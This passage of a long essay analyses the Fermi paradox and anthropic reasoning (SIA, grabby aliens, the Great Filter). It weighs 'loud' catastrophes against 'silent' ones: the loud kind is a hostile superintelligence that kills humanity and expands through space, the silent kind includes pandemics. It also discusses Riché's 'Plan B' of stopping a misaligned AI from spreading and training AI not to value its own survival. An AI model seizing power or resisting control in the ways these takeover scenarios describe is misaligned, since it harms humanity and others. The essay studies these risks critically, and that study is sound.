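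Our own future would provide the remaining evidence. The probability that humanity expands through space is q, so if we began to expand, we would multiply P(q)/q by q and get back P(q). Olson and Ord call the day this happens E-Day. The more hopeful estimate would come after the danger had passed, so our descendants could use it only to learn about other civilizations. E-Day could also be the day a machine that had killed us began to expand, because the definition of q used here includes that case.

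### Which dangers become more likely

A low q could have a harmless explanation, such as civilizations preferring to stay at home. Olson and Ord considered whether SIA could lower only the probability that civilizations choose to expand, leaving their probability of survival unchanged, and concluded that it couldn't. Suppose that to expand, a civilization must survive until it has the technology (probability q₁) and then choose to use it (probability q₂), and that the two are independent. Since q is the product of q₁ and q₂, dividing by q means dividing by both. If each is equally likely at first to be 10% or 90%, this lowers the average of each from 50% to 18%.

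So every independent cause of failure that all human-stage civilizations face becomes more likely. These causes include engineered pandemics, nuclear wars, permanent stagnation, and a superintelligence that kills its makers and then breaks down. A danger that exists only on Earth does not become more likely, because it has no bearing on how many civilizations like ours there are.

A hostile superintelligence that expands passes both tests, in the sense that matters for q, although its makers are dead. This is why Grace could argue that SIA makes such machines less of a threat. If q is 0.5 or 0.001 and four out of five expansions are catastrophes, as in the last section, the outlook for a human-stage civilization is:

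| Outcome | Before any evidence | After an empty sky | After Olson and Ord's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud catastrophe that expands | 20% | 17% | 0.16% |
| Good expansion | 5% | 4% | 0.04% |
| No visible expansion | 75% | 79% | 99.8% |

The second column uses the four universes and the third uses the log-uniform prior. Under SIA, a loud takeover and a good future among the stars each become about a hundred times less likely, so the ratio between them stays at four to one, as it did with the empty sky. The chance that something else will stop us, or that we will stop ourselves, before anything expands goes up.

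This argument depends on whether expanders leave room for new civilizations, not on whether they are visible. Machines that hid from astronomers but prevented anyone from evolving would use up free space just as a loud expansion does. If the machines only watched, as some of the quiet probes described earlier would, they could spread everywhere without making a civilization like ours less likely to arise. A takeover by such machines counts as a silent catastrophe, and SIA would not lower its probability.

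### Grabby aliens and human earliness

Hanson and colleagues also reasoned from our existence, but they started from its date, arguing that humanity has appeared surprisingly early. Their argument relies on hard steps, which are stages in evolution so improbable that a planet will usually become uninhabitable before completing them. A planet's chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization.

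About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last about 2,000 times as long. Most civilizations should therefore appear in the distant future, on long-lived planets. Hanson and colleagues calculated that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

They explained our early date by a deadline. If "grabby" civilizations (their name for loud aliens in this model) will soon fill the universe, nobody can arise later in the places they occupy, and most civilizations that see an empty sky must appear early. The model has three parameters, each of which they estimated from a simple observation:

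- **The number of hard steps.** Hard steps that do get completed take about equally long on average. Life began on Earth after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve or thirteen steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left here, which suggests about four. They used six, with a range from three to twelve.
- **The rate at which grabby civilizations appear.** They assumed that our date is typical of the dates when such civilizations begin. It can serve as a data point even if we never become one, they argued, just as you can estimate a planet's gravity from how high you could jump, without jumping.
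- **The speed of expansion.** We see no alien territory, which suggests that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

They concluded from this that grabby civilizations now hold 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

Olson and Ord's assumptions lead to a similar conclusion through a different calculation. Combining SIA's estimate of α with the formula for free space shows that, on average, half the universe should be occupied by now, however fast civilizations expand. But our earliness doesn't affect SIA's estimate. Civilizations that appear a trillion years from now are not in our situation, so the estimate is the same whether or not a deadline prevents them.

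The grabby aliens model can also be used to estimate how common silent catastrophes are. Let R be the number of quiet civilizations for each grabby one, so that R is roughly 1/q. If grabby civilizations expand at nearly the speed of light, R must exceed about 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in the Galaxy. So if more than one in 10,000 human-stage civilizations goes on to expand, we should not expect even one ruined planet among the Galaxy's 100 billion or more stars. At half the speed of light, the threshold is about one in 1,250. If quiet civilizations last a million years, R must exceed ten million before we should expect one to be active in the Galaxy now.

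These conditions for finding neighbours are often mistaken for forecasts of our own chances. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson corrected both Kipping and the astronomer Avi Loeb on this point. If there have been no other civilizations in the Galaxy, 10,000 is an upper limit on R, and our chance of expanding may be high. Hanson and colleagues did note that SIA weights values of R in proportion to R, which is another form of Olson and Ord's division by q.

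In a video that Hanson quoted, Kipping raised three objections to the model. He said that nobody knows whether evolution had any hard steps, that planets around red dwarfs may be uninhabitable (which would remove most of the later civilizations), and that the claim that aliens expand almost too fast to see looks impossible to refute. He preferred to think that civilizations like ours arise easily and almost never become visible. Hanson replied that we will learn from our own engineering how fast expansion can be, and that Kipping's alternative is very bad news about our future. A commenter pointed out that it need not be bad news, because civilizations might prefer to stay close together. Hanson is right about the bad news only if a silent catastrophe is usually what keeps civilizations from becoming visible.

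*Does our early date support the model at all?*

The inference from earliness also faces a logical objection, similar to one philosophers have made against the doomsday argument. To find our date surprising, we have to imagine knowing the whole history of stars and planets without knowing when we live. Nobody has ever been in that position, and it is hard to say how probable grabby aliens should seem from it. A slightly different starting point reverses the conclusion. If grabby civilizations fill the universe and endure, nearly all observers will belong to them and live long after us. Someone who didn't yet know whether they belonged to such a civilization should then find our position more surprising if the grabby aliens hypothesis is true than if it is false. *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta 2023) also presents an anthropic argument (one from the conditions for our own existence)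 against the hypothesis.

The model avoids the reversal by comparing when civilizations begin and ignoring how many observers they later contain. This is a reasonable choice of reference class, but nothing in SSA makes it the correct one.

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, rebuilds the model with explicit versions of both rules. He was almost certain under SIA that many grabby civilizations will appear in the part of the universe we could affect, but about 85% confident under SSA that none will, mainly because he found our arrival date easier to explain if long-lived stars have no habitable planets. Someone certain that planets around those stars are habitable should reach the opposite conclusion.

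SIA's pessimism can look moderate. In the simulated universe that best fitted the evidence under either rule, about 2.5% of civilizations like ours become grabby, and grabby civilizations already control 22% of the universe. The chance that light from one reaches us in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million.

Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that Cook's conclusion was built into his priors. Cook's prior for the longest time a planet can stay habitable had a median of about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson put the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion. Cook also gave more weight to a small number of hard steps. Hanson had always accepted that few hard steps or short-lived planets could also explain why we appeared so early. So he and Cook agree on the alternatives, and their disagreement is largely about red dwarfs. Astronomers may eventually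 settle it by studying the planets around these stars.

### Objections to SIA

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment called the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories. Both fit all the existing data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, since SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely. Most people think the philosopher is absurdly overconfident, and Olson and Ord's 99.9% confidence about spacecraft speeds is uncomfortably similar.

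Some authors accept this kind of conclusion. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* argues that life probably spreads between the stars on its own, because universes where this happens contain more observers. If so, our galaxy should have many planets with life, and either the filter is ahead of us or alien civilizations are hiding nearby.

SIA also has trouble with infinite universes. As one commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out, SIA gives overwhelming support to an infinite universe, but every infinite universe with some civilizations has infinitely many, so we can't use their number to tell whether civilizations are common or rare. Olson and Ord avoid this by counting observers per unit of volume. That seems natural for a universe that looks much the same everywhere, but it doesn't follow from SIA.

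*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises a different objection, which accepts SIA but also counts observers who live in computer simulations. Suppose one human-stage civilization in 1,000 survives to expand, and each survivor simulates a million civilizations that seem to themselves to be at our stage. The simulated civilizations outnumber the originals a thousand to one, and they can see an empty sky even if the real one is full. SIA then counts against the doomsday conclusion by favouring universes where many civilizations survive, because the survivors create most of the observers in our apparent situation. This may not be comforting, since our own future would depend on whoever ran the simulation.

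Someone who rejects SIA may still have to accept its results. Olson derived his results from full non-indexical conditioning, under which a theory gains more support the more likely it makes the existence of someone with exactly our memories and observations. For observers who know as much as we do, this rule gives the same results as SIA.

Someone who gives our existence no weight keeps the last section's estimate, a 42% probability that q is 0.5 after seeing an empty sky. SSA gives the same answer if the reference class contains only human-stage civilizations. If it contains every observer who ever lives, expansion matters because it creates so many observers. If a civilization that expands has a million times as many observers as one at our stage, about one observer in 500,000 lives at the human stage when half of all civilizations expand (q = 0.5), compared with about one in 1,000 when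 q is 0.001. Finding ourselves at the human stage then lowers the probability that q is 0.5 to about 0.15%, roughly what Olson and Ord's method gives.

That version of SSA can even change our estimate of the ratio of loud catastrophes to good expansions, which neither the sky nor SIA could do. Machines that replaced their makers might have no experiences, and then only good expansions would add observers to the reference class. Suppose q is 0.001, and we think it equally likely that 90% or 10% of expansions are good. If most expansions are catastrophes, a much larger share of all observers live at the human stage, so finding ourselves there would raise the probability that most are catastrophes from 50% to about 90%. If the machines do have experiences and are as numerous as the observers in good expansions, the probability stays at 50%.

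## What the distinction changes about stakes and priorities

An engineered pandemic and a hostile superintelligence could each kill everyone alive and prevent whatever humanity might have built in space. To someone who cares only about people living now, the two would be equally bad. But a silent catastrophe like the pandemic usually leaves the galaxies our descendants would have reached open to other civilizations, while a superintelligence that expands through space may take them all, prevent new civilizations from evolving there and harm any that already exist.

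### The region at stake

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) defines the *affectable universe* as everything that a signal leaving Earth now could ever reach. This sphere has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years (in comoving distance) and contains about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, so we could affect less than 5% of the galaxies in it. Probes that kept accelerating back to 80% of the speed of light would get 80% as far as light does, and so could reach only about half the volume.

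In about 150 billion years, the space between groups of galaxies will be expanding too fast for anything to cross, and the Local Group, with its 55 galaxies, will be cut off. Until then, outsiders could still settle galaxies that a silent catastrophe had left empty. Ord warns that these limits may not hold if the expansion of the universe doesn't keep accelerating, as the standard model predicts it will.

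Ord (2020) estimates in *The Precipice* that the region of the universe we can reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. A century's delay would therefore lose us about one part in fifty million of it, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes an existential catastrophe even slightly less likely.

### Comparing the losses

Let the region be worth 1 if our descendants fill it and things go well. Suppose that without us, other civilizations would eventually fill a share f of it, and would create a times as much value per galaxy as we would. Let m be the value that machines would create per galaxy after a takeover, on the same scale. If the machines occupy everything we would have had, then

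Loss from a silent catastrophe = 1 − fa

Loss from a loud catastrophe = 1 − m

If others would fill half the region with equal value, a silent catastrophe costs half of what the region could have been worth. A loud one whose machines create nothing of value costs all of it. With f still at one half, other values for a and m give:

| Value others would create, a | Value machines would create, m | Silent loss | Loud loss |
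|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |

A negative value means that suffering outweighs everything good. In the fourth row, aliens would do as much harm as we would do good, so worthless machines that kept them out would be less bad than leaving the region open to them. In the last row, the machines create suffering, and losing the region to them is four times as bad as leaving it to others. The loud catastrophe is worse whenever m is less than fa.

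These losses depend on whether something occupies the region, and only indirectly on whether astronomers could see it. Bostrom's calculating device would be loud, but if it never left the solar system, it would leave other galaxies as free for others to settle as a pandemic would. A hidden network of machines that stopped anyone else from settling would be silent, but it would cause as great a loss as a loud expansion. Vacuum decay would be worse than either, because a bubble that started here would eventually destroy every civilization in the affectable universe.

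### Would anyone take our place?

In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Lukas Finnveden estimated f by simulating civilizations that appeared at random in a sphere 40 billion light-years in radius, spread at 80% of the speed of light and kept whatever they reached first. He chose how often they appeared by combining the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) with the fact that nobody has reached us.

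Finnveden estimates that probes from Earth would, on average, be the first to arrive in only 5% of the space they could reach. If Earth sent none, other civilizations would eventually take 64% of that 5%, and the remaining 36% would stay empty. When he varied his assumptions about planet formation, travel speed and how long civilizations take to evolve, the share that others would take ranged from about 50% to 80%.

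With an f of 0.64, the loss from a silent catastrophe is 36% of our share if aliens would create as much value as we would. If they would create half as much, the loss is 68%. If they would do as much harm as we would do good, it is 164%.

Other civilizations would hold the remaining 95% of the reachable space, 19 times our share, and a hostile superintelligence from Earth might invade their territory. If the superintelligence destroyed one nineteenth of that territory, and it was as valuable per galaxy as ours would have been, the harm would equal the loss of everything we could have had. Finnveden cites Phil Torres, who expects civilizations to attack their neighbours for fear of being attacked first, and Sandberg, who suggests that defenders might be able to destroy so much of their own resources that nobody would gain by invading. Civilizations that settled those galaxies earlier would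 also have had time to prepare.

All these figures depend on SIA. Someone who concludes, as Sandberg and colleagues did, that we are probably alone should set f close to zero. A silent catastrophe is then as great a loss as a loud one that creates nothing of value. SIA therefore makes silent catastrophes look more likely, but also makes each one look like a smaller loss.

Riché (2025), in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, uses decision theory to reach similar figures. Under evidential decision theory, we consider what our choice reveals about the choices of anyone who reasons exactly as we do. In a large enough universe, we have exact copies on other planets, and more of them if civilizations are common. Our choices then matter most in fairly crowded universes, where other civilizations would take our place. Under causal decision theory, we consider only what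 our choice causes, so our choices matter most in universes where we would have the region to ourselves.

On the evidential view, Riché estimates the share of our resources that others would recover at 64% using Finnveden's simulation and 84% using Cook's model from the Center on Long-Term Risk. On the causal view, he considers the claim mostly false. He suggests that someone torn between the two theories should mostly follow the evidential one, because it multiplies the importance of each choice by the number of copies. This reasoning is questionable because it could favor any theory that implies large enough effects.

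Humanity's successors might also evolve on Earth, which Riché points out should stay habitable for another one to two billion years. At Ord's rate of loss, a delay of 100 million years would shrink the reachable region by about 2%, plus whatever others took in the meantime. A new intelligent species could still evolve after a virus that killed only humans, but not after replicators ate the biosphere, although both catastrophes are silent.

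### The objection that we know nothing about aliens

We have never met an alien, so any value for a is a guess. Riché argues that it should be near 1, because we know so little about what any civilization will do in the far future that learning whether its ancestors were human or alien should hardly change our estimate. He guesses that other civilizations would create 95–99% as much value as ours with the same resources.

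But not knowing what aliens would do doesn't by itself make *a* equal to 1. Suppose half of all alien civilizations would do as much good as we would, and the other half would do as much harm. Then the average value of *a* is zero, and a silent catastrophe loses as much value as if nobody replaced us. Finnveden notes that a human reader is more likely to share the values of other humans than those of aliens, though goals might converge to some extent. We can also try to influence what our descendants do, but not what happens on a planet a billion light-years away.

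Riché's argument works only if our distant descendants will be about as foreign to us as aliens are. That may happen if values keep changing for a billion years, but it is much less likely if the first people to send out probes can build their own values into the machines and keep those values from changing.

### What prevention is worth

A civilization that avoids a pandemic may still lose control of a superintelligence later. Suppose every civilization that avoids silent catastrophes expands, but only one expansion in five is good and the rest create nothing of value. If a good expansion that fills our region is worth 1, preventing a silent catastrophe gives us a future worth 0.2 on average. If other civilizations with the same odds would fill half the region without us, they would create 0.1 on average, so the net gain is 0.1. Turning a loud takeover into a good expansion gains the full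 1, ten times as much.

The ratio depends mainly on how likely we are to keep control of AI. If we had a 90% chance and other civilizations had 20%, preventing a silent catastrophe would gain 0.8. So people who are optimistic about AI have more reason to worry about silent catastrophes such as pandemics.

In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, Riché (2025) multiplies the 84% by 90%, a slightly more cautious guess about alien values, and concludes that alien civilizations would replace about 75% of the value of humanity's expansion. Preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75% less than if no one replaced us.

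In his more optimistic scenario, humanity has a 50% chance of keeping control of AI. If it fails, the hostile machines have a 50% chance of spreading through space. His formulas give these gains for a change of one percentage point, in hundredths of the value of a good expansion:

| What becomes one percentage point more likely | Nobody replaces us | Others replace 75% |
|---|---|---|
| An expansion from Earth of any kind, with the same mix of good and bad | 0.67 | 0.17 |
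| Hostile machines take over but never expand | 0 | 0.50 |
| An expansion from Earth, if there is one, is good | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The second row describes what Riché calls "Plan B", which is to keep a hostile AI from spreading if we fail to control it. In effect, this turns a loud catastrophe into a silent one. It saves nobody on Earth and has no value if other civilizations are worthless or don't exist. If they would make good use of the galaxies we left them, Plan B could matter more than preventing extinction.

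Riché gives two reasons to think this is possible: destroying humanity takes less ability than destroying it and surviving afterwards, and developers may train AI systems not to care about their own survival or long-term influence. One objection is that developers who can shape a machine's goals that well should use the ability to stop it from killing anyone. But training a machine not to care about its own future may also serve that aim, because it would have less reason to seize power.

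To show what might be at stake, Riché looked at grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder in this field. In 2024 it spent 4.0% of its grant budget on biosecurity and pandemics and 18.4% on risks from advanced AI. His conclusion would count against the biosecurity and pandemic grants only if a funder valued them solely for their effects on the far future, because preventing a pandemic also saves the people it would have killed.

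He further speculates that some AI safety work could be harmful if it kept humanity alive without making a good expansion more likely, because it might help hostile machines reach space. That conclusion depends on guesses about how many aliens there are and what they value, and on a disputed decision theory. It would take much better evidence to justify neglecting human survival.

### The case for putting silent risks first

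The Great Filter argument supports the opposite priority. The more likely we think a late filter is, the more we should worry about silent catastrophes and the less about machines that expand.

Suppose that, judging by the technology alone, we face a 10% chance of a loud takeover and a 2% chance of a silent catastrophe. Suppose we also have 20% credence in a late filter that ends almost every civilization silently. The overall chance of a loud takeover is then 8%, and the chance of a silent catastrophe is 21.6%. Taking the filter into account changes the loud takeover from five times as likely as the silent catastrophe to a little more than a third as likely.

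It is less clear what to do about the extra risk. Alexander (2014), in *Don't Fear the Filter*, doubts that nuclear war or global warming could stop almost every civilization. If he is right, most of the added 20% comes from a danger nobody has identified, and a better vaccine might do nothing about it. General protections, such as refuges or stores of food and knowledge, would then make more sense than work on one familiar threat.

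The example also leaves out harmless explanations. If civilizations usually survive but stay at home, part of the 20% is no catastrophe at all.

### Future filter fatalism

Even general protections run into a problem that Carl Shulman raised in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012). He starts from a story philosophers use, in which a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, but Death had predicted his escape and already planned to find him there.

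If a late filter stops almost every civilization, it also stops almost every civilization that tries to avoid it. So if a civilization like ours adopts some strategy for getting past the filter, that is strong evidence that the strategy doesn't work. To expect success, Shulman argues, we would need a very good strategy and great confidence that hardly anyone else had tried anything as good. Knowing about the Great Filter isn't enough, since many other civilizations must have known about it too.

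Suppose we knew that a million civilizations had reached our stage and that none had visibly expanded. If half of them had tried a strategy that gave each more than a six in a million chance of expanding, we would expect more than three expansions, and the chance of seeing none would be below 5%. If only ten had tried it, the strategy could have had up to about a 26% chance of working before the chance of seeing no expansions fell below 5%. A rarely tried strategy could therefore still be good, but we would need a reason to think that few civilizations had tried it.

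The post *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox* proposes choosing a strategy at random, so that the choice doesn't follow from anything we share with other civilizations. It acknowledges that the sky might be empty because everyone chose at random, and suggests a "meta-random" strategy instead. But if a random choice succeeded once in a thousand attempts, a million civilizations that made one would have produced about a thousand expansions. Given an empty sky, the method could work well only if very few civilizations had thought of it.

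The fatalist argument holds only if the filter is late. If almost no civilizations have reached our stage, the empty sky is no evidence of which strategies work. The argument also applies only to strategies that lead to visible expansion. If some policy let civilizations live safely and inconspicuously at home, all of them could have adopted it successfully, and we would see the same sky. Shulman himself allows that a strategy might improve our chances even if we remained almost certain to fail.

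In the example above, most of the 21.6% may be beyond our control, because nearly all of it comes from the 20% credence in a late filter, and in that case little we do is likely to help. The risk we can probably reduce comes from the other 80%, where a loud takeover has a 10% chance and a silent catastrophe 2%, and the original order of priorities still holds there.

### Weighing the sky against other evidence

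Those original estimates come from direct evidence about technology, which can outweigh what we learn from the sky. In the earlier example with four possible universes, the empty sky lowered the chance of a loud takeover from 20% to 17%. Suppose computer scientists then found evidence five times as likely if such a takeover lay ahead as if it did not. The chance would rise to about 50%.

SIA is much harder to outweigh. In the same example, Olson and Ord's update lowered the chance to 0.16%, and the new evidence would raise it only to 0.8%. To return to 20%, we would need evidence about 156 times as likely if a takeover lay ahead as if one did not.

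For someone mainly concerned with the far future, however, this hardly matters. Let q again be the chance that a human-stage civilization expands, and suppose it is either 0.5 or 0.001. Under SIA, the probabilities of these two values are about 0.2% and 99.8%. A measure that raised our chance of expanding by one hundredth of its current value would add 0.005 if q is 0.5, but only 0.00001 if q is 0.001. Multiplied by its probability, each gain comes to about 0.00001. The two possibilities therefore deserve equal weight in our plans, just as they would if we had thought them equally likely and never used SIA.

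Finnveden makes the same point without the numbers. If no civilization ever colonizes space, there may be a great many civilizations like ours, but each has little influence on the future. These two effects roughly cancel, so he recommends acting on the scenarios that seem most likely before we count our own existence as evidence. Someone who cares mostly about people alive now has no such reason to discount a late filter, because a silent catastrophe would kill those people whether or not their descendants could have reached other galaxies.

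If the filter is early, an empty sky is no reason to worry less about AI, because too few civilizations have existed for us to expect to see their machines. An early filter also makes a silent catastrophe worse, since nobody else is likely to use the galaxies we leave behind. The stakes of loud and silent catastrophes are then equal (unless the machines create value or suffering of their own), and which to prioritize depends on how likely each one is and how easily we could prevent it.

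If alien civilizations are common, more is at stake in loud risks than in silent ones. Using Finnveden's f of 0.64, and assuming that aliens would create as much value as we would and the machines would create none, a loud catastrophe loses 2.8 times as much value as a silent one. A silent risk would have to be 2.8 times as likely, or 2.8 times as easy to reduce, to deserve the same effort.

### Other people's machines

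If loud catastrophes happen elsewhere, the machines that cause them could end our civilization too. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, considers this a neglected danger, because even if we learn to control our own AI, we have no obvious way to control anyone else's. He thinks any advanced civilization we meet will probably be a superintelligence. It might attack us because it couldn't be sure of our intentions, or because it wanted to take the Solar System's resources before we could use them.

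He supports the first possibility with a simple game in which an alien civilization that picks up our signals can reply, stay silent or destroy us. Replying and staying silent gain it nothing, while destroying us means it never has to fear us. Attacking is therefore its best move, but only because the game leaves out any downside to attacking and any benefit from contact. A civilization that valued trade, or that might reveal itself to a third civilization by attacking, could do better by not destroying us.

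Naudé recommends speeding up AI development and keeping the economy growing until we can expand into the galaxy. This seems unwise. Hanson and colleagues estimated that we might meet expanding aliens in 200 million to two billion years. A century is at most one part in two million of that time, so hurrying would make little difference against a rival with a head start of millions of years. It could, however, make us more likely to lose control of our own machines, which is a much more immediate danger.

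### Mistakes about the cosmos

These comparisons all assume that we understand the universe fairly well. In *Beware Cosmic Errors*, Hanson imagines a dry grassland thousands of miles wide that seems not to have burned for millions of years. Either sparks are extremely rare, or the grassland is not what it seems. Hidden barriers may stop fires from spreading, or fires may sweep through regularly and leave no record. Humanity, like a spark in that grassland, looks capable of spreading across the cosmos, yet nothing seems to have done so in fourteen billion years.

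Hanson concludes that at least one of four things must be true: we are much further from expanding than we think, life like ours is extremely rare, long-distance travel is impossible, or frequent cosmic-scale disasters kill everything and erase the evidence. He considers rarity the best explanation but warns against forgetting the others.

If machines can't travel between galaxies, a loud catastrophe can affect at most our own galaxy, and a silent one makes no difference to the others, since we couldn't have reached them anyway. If hidden disasters regularly clear the whole cosmos, they would eventually end a good expansion as well as a bad one, so we have less to lose from either kind of catastrophe. Life on Earth has lasted about four billion years, so such disasters would have to be rare or spare simple organisms, but a disaster that spared microbes could still destroy every civilization.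 Neither a vaccine nor a well-behaved superintelligence would necessarily protect us from it, though a superintelligence that remained under human control might at least help us find out whether such disasters happen.
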